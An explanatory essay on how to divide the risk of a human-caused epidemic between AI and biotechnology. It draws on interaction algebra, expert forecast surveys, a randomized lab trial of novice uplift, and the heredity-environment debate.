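# How much of biological risk is due to AI? Dividing a risk among causes that act together

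## Why a risk with two necessary causes has no single division

Biological risk is the probability, usually per year, that people bring about a large epidemic, on purpose or by accident. A state weapons programme could do it, and so could a lone attacker or a laboratory with a leak, so a figure for the risk means little until its author names the outcome and the actors it covers. (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) applies the related word "biorisk" to biological events more generally.)

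For decades, worry about biological risk centred on biotechnology, meaning the non-AI tools and knowledge for working with organisms, such as gene synthesis (making DNA to order), published laboratory methods and equipment. AI is now a worry too, because people can use chatbots to learn laboratory procedures and specialised models to design proteins and viral genomes. If someone used both AI and biotechnology to produce an epidemic, it would have at least two causes, and policymakers would like to know how much of the risk is due to each.

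In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined executives of DNA-synthesis companies in an open letter asking legislators to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the letter as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories write that the weakness they want to fix is old. Scientists published ways to rebuild viruses from strands of DNA more than two decades ago, and synthesis firms formed a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009. The signatories propose this rule for biotechnology partly because of AI, whose pace they call new and which they say may wear away the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. But they also write that the case for screening does not depend on any particular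 view of AI.

Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask whether the government should regulate AI in biology and whether it would tighten the rules on DNA synthesis. Members of a House subcommittee had raised both subjects the previous December. *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2025) quotes one member asking for early signs of AI-enabled misuse and another asking which gene-synthesis provisions would stop the threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as parts of a single process, "bioconvergence", in which AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation together put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people.

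### Risk without AI and risk that AI adds

The most natural first step in dividing the risk is to ask what it would be if AI did not exist. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes "AI-agnostic" risk, which exists with or without AI, from "AI-enhanced" risk. Her analysis covers the tools of autumn 2023. She finds that both novices and trained scientists could already cause biological harm without AI. Novices could learn the basic science from school courses and online videos, although many would lack the laboratory practice needed for production. Trained scientists had the research literature and their own experience.

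In her account, AI's effect depended on who was using which tool. A chatbot could save a novice the work of finding and piecing together information, but would do little for an expert's core abilities. Biological design tools, models that predict or generate biological molecules, could help an expert look for something more dangerous than what exists in nature, but a novice would probably fail to operate them. She warns policymakers that focusing on AI alone may draw effort away from gaps in biosecurity that predate AI.

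Some of these findings are out of date. In 2023 Batalis wrote that it was unclear whether a chatbot gave any advantage over an internet search. In June 2026 the signatories of the open letter wrote that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities, though they called the evidence about present-day threats mixed. The distinction still holds, but it has to be tied to a date. "The risk that AI adds" is relative to a baseline, which might be a world with no AI or one in which AI had stopped at the models of 2023. The second baseline will normally give a smaller figure, because it already includes some AI help.

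Batalis observes that an AI-generated design is a digital prediction, which harms nobody until someone makes the organism or molecule in the physical world. Suppose that people could not design a certain pathogen without AI, and that only a well-equipped laboratory could build it. The AI model and the laboratory are then jointly necessary causes, because neither produces the outcome without the other. Biotechnology alone may be enough to copy a known pathogen. Real biological risk presumably includes both kinds of case, and the first kind is why the risk has no single division.

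### The four-cell table

Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent in a world with both AI and biotechnology, and zero in a world that is missing one or both.

| Yearly risk | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without biotechnology | 0 | 0 |
| With biotechnology | 0 | 1% |

A four-cell table can show the risk with neither cause, with each alone, and with both. There are two obvious ways to calculate AI's contribution from it. One is the but-for difference, which is the current risk minus the risk if one cause were absent and everything else stayed the same. Removing AI would reduce the risk from 1 percent to zero, and so would removing biotechnology. By this measure, each accounts for all of the risk, so their shares add up to 200 percent.

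The other way is to measure each cause's added-first contribution, which is the rise in risk when that cause is added to a world without the other causes. Adding AI to a world without biotechnology leaves the risk at zero, and so does adding biotechnology to a world without AI. The two shares therefore sum to zero, although the risk with both causes present is 1 percent.

The arithmetic in this example is correct, and better data would not help, because the example already gives every relevant number. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* that the same problem arises for harms that have already happened. If each of two exposures was necessary, computing the necessity of each separately can give shares that sum to well over 100 percent.

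A little algebra locates the problem. Write *p*₀₀ for the risk with neither cause, *p*₁₀ for the risk with AI alone, *p*₀₁ for the risk with biotechnology alone and *p*₁₁ for the risk with both. Then, whatever the four numbers are,

*p*₁₁ = *p*₀₀ + (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀) + (*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀) + (*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀).

The total risk equals the risk with neither AI nor biotechnology, plus the effect of AI alone, plus the effect of biotechnology alone, plus a remainder called the interaction term. VanderWeele (2012), in *Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease*, gets the same expression for this term by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect.

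Each of the first three parts can be assigned to one source. The risk with neither cause present belongs to the background, and each separate effect belongs to the cause that produces it on its own. The interaction term appears only when both causes are present, and nothing in the table ties it more to one than to the other. In the invented example, the interaction term is the entire 1 percent.

Unlike two necessary causes, two taps filling a tub have effects that add. If one runs at 3 litres a minute and the other at 2, the tub gains 5 litres a minute. Turning off the first tap reduces the flow by 3 litres a minute, and opening it first adds 3, so its but-for difference equals its added-first contribution. The interaction term is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the only possible division is 60 percent to the first tap and 40 percent to the second. In general, a cause's but-for difference is its added-first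 contribution plus the interaction term, so the two measures are equal exactly when that term is zero.

### A case nearer to the real one

The all-or-nothing example is too extreme, since Batalis is surely right that some risk exists without AI. In a less extreme example, the risk is 0.1 percent with neither cause (people can spread a natural disease), 0.1 percent with AI alone, 0.4 percent with biotechnology alone and 1 percent with both. These numbers are also invented, but it is realistic that AI alone adds no risk, because a design on a screen can't infect anyone.

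The separate effects are zero for AI and 0.3 points for biotechnology, and the interaction term is 0.6 points. AI's share of the total is therefore 60 percent by the but-for difference and 0 percent by the added-first contribution. Biotechnology's shares are 90 and 30 percent, and someone could quote any of these four figures in good faith.

If the CSET distinction is read as a division, the result depends on which cause is counted first. Counting biotechnology first splits the total of 1 percent into 0.4 that is AI-agnostic and 0.6 that AI adds. Counting AI first splits the same total into 0.1 without biotechnology and 0.9 that biotechnology adds. The interaction term goes to whichever cause is counted last. Biotechnology did come first historically, which is a good reason to use that order when deciding what to do about a new technology, but a weaker reason for thinking that AI contributed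 more. Batalis doesn't conclude that AI contributed more; she uses the distinction to separate old problems from new ones.

All of these calculations set a cause's share equal to its separate effect plus some weight times the interaction term. The weight is 1 for the but-for difference, 0 for the added-first contribution, and one half for an equal split. Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when they divide a model's output among its inputs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that fourteen methods in use for this can all be written as weighted sums of independent effects and interaction effects, with different weights. Some of the methods assign part of an interaction to an input that wasn't involved in it, and some leave part of an interaction unassigned.

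Symmetry supports giving AI and biotechnology equal shares of the risk, but it doesn't fix those shares at one half. Swapping the labels "AI" and "biotechnology" in the all-or-nothing table changes nothing, so any rule that uses only the table must treat the two alike. Shares of 100 percent each or zero each would satisfy this. Getting 50 percent each also requires the shares to add up to the whole, and that requirement comes from the person who wants a division. Luo and colleagues, who give two jointly necessary causes half the responsibility each, justify the rule by symmetry and fairness and acknowledge that such rules are typically fixed in advance to suit the legal or practical context. The equal split also depends on how the causes are counted. If "biotechnology" is divided into gene synthesis and laboratory skill, both necessary, AI's equal share drops from a half to a third although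 nothing in the world has changed.

The interaction term can also be negative. An attacker might need one piece of information that a chatbot and a search engine could supply equally well. Removing either one would not stop the attack, so each has a but-for difference of zero, yet whichever is added first accounts for the entire risk. Luo and colleagues call this pattern parallel and use synergistic for causes that need each other. If neither cause ever prevents the harm, the interaction term equals the probability of synergistic cases minus the probability of parallel ones. A positive term then proves that some cases need both causes. If the term is zero, the overall risk has a unique division, but synergistic and parallel cases may still both occur, with equal probability.

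Epidemiologists often measure effects as ratios, but whether two causes interact depends on whether ratios or differences are used, as the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains. Suppose AI doubles a risk of 0.1 percent, biotechnology triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. On the ratio scale there is no interaction, because two times three is six. On the difference scale the interaction is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points, which is a third of the total risk of 0.6 percent. Shares must add up to the total, so the difference scale is the relevant one for dividing a risk, and a finding of "no interaction" on the ratio scale does not mean the risk can be divided.

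### What people want to know when they ask for a share

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "share", which serves for at least three different questions.

The but-for difference is the amount of risk that would vanish without AI. It compares a world with AI to one without it, and has a definite value once the baseline is fixed. It suits a government considering whether to restrict a model. The but-for differences for separate causes need not add up to 100 percent of the risk, because nobody is going to remove each cause separately and then add the results.

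The question may instead be who should answer for the harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the open letter for *Fortune*, described the danger as one that the AI companies' own technology had helped create, which a reader can easily take as a charge of responsibility. Shares of responsibility usually do have to add up, because there is a single sum of damages to divide. But the causal facts alone no longer settle the division. Whether a company took reasonable care may matter more than the size of any term in the algebra. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Strassfeld finds several meanings in the claim that one cause was more important than another, and proposes combining two of them to apportion legal responsibility.

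Shares of a risk are a poor guide to where more effort would reduce it most. Epidemiologists study interactions partly to decide where to intervene, and a tutorial by VanderWeele and Knol (2014) includes methods for choosing which groups to target. Suppose an attacker needs both usable guidance from AI and the necessary DNA, and has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each. The risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance halves the risk, so the better target is the one that is cheaper to halve. If DNA screening does this at a tenth of the cost of restricting AI models, screening is the better choice, even for someone convinced that AI is entirely to blame. This reasoning could explain why AI executives signed a letter about DNA orders. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* similarly advises layering safeguards over several steps of the path to harm, where they can stop threats whether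 or not AI is involved.

Three methods recur in fields that divide joint effects among their causes. But-for comparison measures how much the risk falls when one cause is removed, and courts use a version of it to decide liability. The attributable fraction is that reduction as a proportion of the total risk. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount a cause adds across every order in which the causes can be added.

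Each of them needs numbers for the cells of the table, and we can observe only one cell, the one with both causes. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. How far those researchers would have got without the model belongs in another cell, which nobody observed. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom believe that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Their judgement is about the direction of the difference between two cells, not its size. To get the size, someone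 has to estimate the risk in a world without AI, or run an experiment that withholds AI from some of the participants.

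## Expert forecasts and a laboratory trial of what AI adds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports how much extra risk 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected from more capable AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half with AI and the rest with only the internet.

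### A fivefold rise and an 80 percent share

The institute asked its participants for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3 percent. It then described thirteen capabilities that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might turn out to have, and asked for the probability again assuming the models had each one. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about troubleshooting experiments. If models could do that, the median expert put the probability at 1.5 percent. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about the same amount.

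The researchers also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law required DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 percent estimate assumes all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the AI measures or the DNA measures would reduce the risk alone. If most attackers would need both a chatbot's help and made-to-order DNA, either set of measures might achieve most of the reduction by itself.

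Most of the experts thought that AI would not reach the virologists' level until after 2030. In fact OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, as the institute found together with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. TIME covered the study under a headline about today's AI making pandemics five times more likely. From there it takes one line of arithmetic to get a share:

(1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.8.

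On this reading, 80 percent of the risk is due to AI.

A later survey makes that reading hard to believe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent. The work began in August 2025 or later, when o3's result on the virology test had been public for months, so anyone who followed the subject could have known that the condition attached to the 1.5 percent had been met.

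This test is imperfect because the two surveys had different respondents, with a larger proportion of superforecasters in the second. The second survey also defined the outcome slightly more widely, as 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, but that should raise the probability if it has any effect. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the original experts whether their estimates had risen as they said they would. Until someone does that, the fivefold rise is a prediction about how experts would change their estimates, and the closest thing to a check on it found no change.

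### What the 0.3 percent already contains

The 80 percent calculation also treats 0.3 percent as the risk in a world without AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute describes that figure as unconditional, meaning it is the risk the experts expected for 2028 given whatever AI they thought would exist by then.

An unconditional forecast is an average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Write *C* for the event that AI matched the top virology team by early 2026, the date in the institute's question. Then

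P(epidemic) = P(*C*) × P(epidemic | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(epidemic | not *C*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take a forecaster whose answers are 0.3 and 1.5 percent and who gives *C* a 10 percent chance. The futures with *C* contribute 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15 points, to her overall forecast. The futures without it must contribute the other 0.15, which makes her risk given "not *C*" about 0.17 percent. Subtracting this from 1.5 gives a share of 89 percent instead of 80. She can't consistently give *C* more than a 20 percent chance, because the futures with *C* would then account for more than her whole 0.3 percent.

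So an unconditional baseline makes AI's share look too small, and the share would still be too small after this correction, because a world in which AI falls short of the best virologists on one test still has plenty of AI in it. To estimate the risk in the cell of the four-cell table that has biotechnology and no AI, the forecaster would have to subtract the effect of every chatbot and design tool she expects, which can't be done from the survey's published medians.

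*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes unconditional forecasts of genetically engineered pandemics from a forecasting tournament and adjusts them for the chance that transformative AI arrives. The adjusted forecasts form a baseline that applies only if the world stays in its "current epistemic regime". The adjustment requires a second forecast, of when such AI will arrive, and any error in that forecast carries over into the baseline.

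### Learning that something is true and making it true

A different problem with the 1.5 percent is that it is a conditional forecast, the risk someone would expect on learning that AI had matched the virologists. To know how much risk the ability causes, we need the effect of an intervention, which is what would happen if someone gave AI that ability and changed nothing else, and this can differ greatly from the forecast.

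A forecaster who learns in early 2026 that AI has matched the best virologists will probably conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general. She will then expect better design tools by 2028 and models that can run long projects by themselves, and she will raise her forecast for those reasons too. Suppose she thinks that progress will be either fast, with a probability of 20 percent, or slow. After hearing the test result she would put the probability of fast progress at 80 percent. Suppose also that, with the virology ability in place, the yearly risk is 1.7 percent if progress is fast and 0.7 percent if it is slow. Her conditional forecast is

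0.8 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.5 percent.

Giving AI the ability by intervention would leave the probability of fast progress where it was, at 20 percent:

0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.9 percent.

Apart from the 1.5, which I have matched to the survey's median, these numbers are invented.

In this example, the extra 0.6 points still belong in AI's share because they come from faster progress in AI, but that reasoning doesn't work for the question about influenza. A forecaster who learns that half of non-experts can synthesise a virus with AI's help may decide that laboratory work is easier than she had believed. She would then raise her estimate of the risk without AI as well, and 0.3 percent would no longer be the right figure to subtract from 1.25.

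### Subtracting one median from another

Even perfect answers from each expert would not make the two medians safe to subtract, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. In this invented panel of three, the medians are the same as the survey's:

| Forecaster | Risk as forecast | Risk if AI passes the test | Rise as a share of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
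| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 93% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| C | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 25% |

Calculating AI's share of the risk from the median forecasts gives 80 percent, which none of the three forecasters believes. The median of their individual shares is 25 percent. Real panels disagree at least as widely as this one. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

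Without these problems, the 80 percent would be an attributable fraction, like those that epidemiologists calculate for smoking. It would compare the risk at two levels of AI, with biotechnology held at its 2028 level. The same question about a 2028 without gene synthesis might well produce another share of 80 percent or more, for the reasons shown in the four-cell table.

### A trial that withheld AI

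An experiment can avoid the problem with conditional forecasts because the experimenters decide who has AI. Hong and colleagues, most of them at a nonprofit called Active Site, recruited people with very little laboratory experience, and an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from AI.

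The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had no human guidance, but the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and everything the tasks required. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

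The trial had so few successes that its result is compatible with very different effects. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. When AI multiplies the success rate by *R*, the but-for share of the AI group's successes is 1 − 1/*R*. That share is 62 percent at the top of the interval and far below zero at the bottom, where AI would have reduced the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

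Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, both analyses suggest that an effect much above 2.6-fold was unlikely for the models and novices in the trial.

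The trial fits into a four-cell table of its own, in which the outcome is finishing the core tasks:

| Share who finish | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without a laboratory | 0 | 0 |
| With a laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues measured the bottom row. The zeros can be filled in without an experiment, because nobody can do bench work without a laboratory. The laboratory's but-for share is therefore 100 percent in either column, however much AI helps. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group had finished, AI's but-for share would have been 80 percent, and the laboratory's would still have been 100 percent.

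Because the trial supplied the laboratory, it also did not test whether a chatbot helps people obtain materials and set up a workspace, as someone outside a trial would have to do. The researchers list the exclusion of these steps among the study's limitations. They also warn against concluding that participants could have carried out a complete project on their own.

### From success at a task to the risk of an epidemic

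The trial measured a skill, but biological risk also depends on how many people try, who they are and what happens afterwards. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far evaluations of AI models are from an estimate of that risk. Estimating the risk from these evaluations requires either an explicit model, such as the one in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, or the judgement of forecasters.

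Parry and colleagues took the second approach. Before the results were known, their median respondent expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the true figures and forecast the risk for 2028 again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

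The forecasters had learned both that AI helped less than they thought and that novices with only the internet did worse than they thought. The second finding concerns how hard the laboratory work is, and it lowers the estimated risk with or without AI. The survey doesn't separate the effects of the two findings, so the missing 0.1 points shouldn't be read as risk that the forecasters had attributed to AI and then withdrew.

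The respondents also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of the outbreak risk was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group finished, a fivefold uplift. The forecast was 1.3 percent if half the participants succeeded and 0.3 percent if 5 percent did.

In these answers, the risk rises more slowly than the success rate, and a simple model roughly reproduces them. Suppose that a third of the 0.3 percent risk comes from people like the trial's novices and grows in proportion to their success rate, while the other two thirds, from states, trained scientists and accidents, stays the same. A fivefold rise in success then gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 percent, and a tenfold rise gives 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 percent. In the fivefold case, AI would account for 80 percent of the novices' successes but only 57 percent of the outbreak risk (0.4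 points out of 0.7). Because these are again conditional forecasts, the 57 percent may partly reflect what the respondents would infer about AI in general.

### Results from 2026

The models in the trial are long out of date, and some of their advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, about half of the people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials used an approach that could not have worked. Part of that task was done entirely on a computer, where a language model ought to be useful, but the models often got it wrong. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could show a larger effect.

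Many people took the 5.2 percent as evidence that the novices were held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. But if bad advice also held them back, better models could raise the AI group's success without anyone becoming more dexterous. Drawing on their own laboratory experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case. If they are right, the trial understates the risk both with and without AI, and it could either overstate or understate AI's share.

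AI's advantage is much clearer in computer-based work. The 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) attempted eight sets of biology tasks, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The same formula as before, 1 − 1/*R*, gives AI a but-for share of 76 percent of the accuracy of those with language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about such people because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

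The share also depends on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials, including one in which Claude Opus 4 improved performance 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved it 1.70-fold. Those ratios correspond to shares of 60 and 41 percent. Anthropic released both models in May 2025, so even specifying "AI as of May 2025" does not determine a single figure.

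### Help beyond which tools?

AI companies usually use a but-for comparison to define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 places a model at its "High" level in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. A senior author on the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), similarly described the trial's question as whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not.

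Other developers use a later baseline, in which people already have AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. The comparison group had an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to know the "marginal risk" of releasing Beam, and the comparison makes sense for that purpose because people who want help from AI can already use Kimi K3. The trial had no laboratory component and too few participants for a statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

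AI as a whole could pose a large risk even if such a trial found a marginal risk of zero. If Beam and Kimi K3 gave equally good help, each would have a but-for difference of zero, like the interchangeable chatbot and search engine. The choice of baseline also matters over a series of releases. If each of ten successive models raised novices' success by 10 percent over the one before, the last would raise it to about 2.6 times its level with the original tools, but every developer could correctly report a marginal increase of only 10 percent.

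## Heredity and environment: the argument that a joint effect has no shares

A larger trial or a more careful survey would give a firmer figure for what AI adds relative to a stated baseline, but it might still not give AI's share of a risk that also requires biotechnology. Geneticists and philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem with heredity and environment, and many of them think a joint effect has no shares.

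In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80 percent and argued that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must therefore be genetic. In the controversy that followed, the geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). He rejects the question of how much of a person's trait is due to genes, as well as the statistics people used to answer it.

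Lewontin argues that when causes interact, their joint effect can't be divided into separate amounts. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he writes, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But when one man only makes mortar for the other, who does all the bricklaying, measuring their contributions by the volume of each material would be absurd. He thinks it even more absurd to credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

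His objection applies only when both causes acted in the same case. He doesn't object to asking which of two alternative causes was at work. A doctor can ask whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common ones, and an investigator can ask whether an outbreak began in a laboratory or in nature.

Phenylketonuria, or PKU, is the standard example. People with this inherited disorder have variants of a gene for an enzyme that processes phenylalanine, which is part of the protein in food. If they eat an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in their blood, and most people with the severe form develop profound intellectual disability. According to MedlinePlus, about 1 in 25,000 American newborns has PKU, but severe signs are now rare because hospitals screen newborns and treatment starts promptly. The main treatment is a diet low in phenylalanine.

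So the disability requires both the gene variants and the phenylalanine. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) credits the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon with pointing out in 1968 that PKU is 100 percent genetic and 100 percent environmental. The physician Charles Scriver calls the gene variants the "ultimate" cause and the phenylalanine the "proximate" one, but these labels don't mean that either cause is larger.

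### Heritability is a share of variation

Since geneticists could not divide a trait between its causes, they divided its variation across a population. Lewontin writes the method as

*Y* − *μ* = (*G* − *μ*) + (*E* − *μ*) + *GE* + *e*.

Here *Y* is one person's score and *μ* is the population average. *G* is the average for everyone with that person's genes, *E* is the average for everyone in that person's environment, *GE* is the interaction and *e* is random error. Broad-sense heritability is the variance of the *G* part divided by the total variance.

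Suppose PKU disables everyone who has both the variants and an ordinary diet, and no one else. In an invented population, half the people have the variants and half, independently, eat an ordinary diet, so a quarter are disabled. If a disabled person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. People with the variants average 0.5 and people without them average 0, and the variance of those averages is 0.0625. Heritability is therefore 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third.

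Changing only the proportion of people who eat an ordinary diet gives very different results:

| Have the variants | Eat an ordinary diet | Variation due to genes (heritability) | Variation due to diet | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

Changing only the genes can have as large an effect on heritability. If everyone in the first population had the variants, heritability would fall from 98 percent to zero, because people would no longer differ in whether they had them. The biology is the same in all these populations, and in each one removing either cause would prevent every case.

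Heritability is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention could achieve. If everyone ate an ordinary diet, the heritability of the disability would be 100 percent, yet a change of diet would prevent it. Removing a source of variation can also increase the total variance. In the middle row, diet accounts for a third of the variance, but putting everyone on an ordinary diet would raise the total from 0.1875 to 0.25.

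Such an analysis can leave out a necessary cause. In the Active Site trial, for example, every participant had a laboratory, so the laboratory explains none of the variation in their results.

High heritability can also hide a social cause. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour when hiring, and this discrimination lowers income. "Economic success" would then count as heritable in the statistics.

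Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait for every combination of genes and environment. The four-cell table is a very small example. Researchers can use a norm of reaction to predict the effect of a new diet or school, but they can seldom obtain one for a complex human trait because they can't raise the same person in several environments. They can come close with fruit flies. Lewontin reproduces data on the survival of larvae at three temperatures, and many of the genotypes' curves cross, so the genotype that survives best at one temperature may do poorly at another.

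He allows one exception, when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects then add, and the analysis of variance recovers them. (The percentages would still depend on how much genes and environments vary, but the size of each effect would not.) He warns that finding little interaction in a study does not justify assuming that the effects add, because a study covering a narrow range of environments will usually miss most of the interaction.

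### When causes contribute separately

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers when it is legitimate to divide an effect among its causes. His example of a legitimate division comes from Newtonian mechanics. Suppose gravity pulls a charged particle downwards with a force of 6 units and an electric field pulls it the same way with a force of 2. Physicists can calculate each force without knowing the other, both forces have the same unit, and the total is their sum, so three quarters of the acceleration is due to gravity. Genes and environments don't each contribute a separate amount of height in this way. Similarly, when AI provides a design and biotechnology provides the means to build it, they don't each contribute a separate amount of the resulting epidemic.

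A common unit isn't enough to divide an effect between two causes if neither could have produced it alone. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, discusses the battle of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. We can count both armies in soldiers, but because the victory depended on both, the British would have no larger share of it even if they had brought ten times as many men.

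Even when effects are additive, they may divide only the difference between two outcomes and not the whole of either. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, also from 2008, Northcott invents a table of plant heights in which an old breed on cheap fertiliser grows to 15 units and a genetically modified breed on expensive fertiliser grows to 85. The effects are additive, with fertiliser contributing 60 of the 70 extra units and breed 10. But the first 15 units also needed both genes and soil, and the table gives no way to divide those. For biological risk, the corresponding remainder is the risk with neither AI nor biotechnology. That remainder is probably small for man-made epidemics, and the interaction term is a larger obstacle to dividing the risk.

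### Causes of health that sum to 100 percent

Public health researchers have often divided joint effects anyway, and Krieger collects examples. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, with 30 percent for tobacco, 35 percent for diet and smaller figures for other causes. The best estimates summed to 97 percent. Doll and Peto knew that one cancer can have several causes and asked readers not to add the figures, but readers did. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he added a row for the total, "200 or more", and a note that the old sum had come out near 100 by coincidence. (Attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos can exceed 100 percent in the same way.)

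Krieger's second target is a 2015 paper in *Science* by Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein, which led to headlines that two thirds of cancer is bad luck. They found a correlation of 0.81 between how often a tissue's stem cells divide and how often that tissue becomes cancerous. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of the variation between tissues that cell division explains, about 65 percent. Krieger quotes a reply by Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin, who imagine exposing the whole population to a chemical that doubles the risk of every kind of cancer. Half of all cases would then be due to the chemical, but the correlation would not change, and cell division would still "explain" two thirds of the variation.

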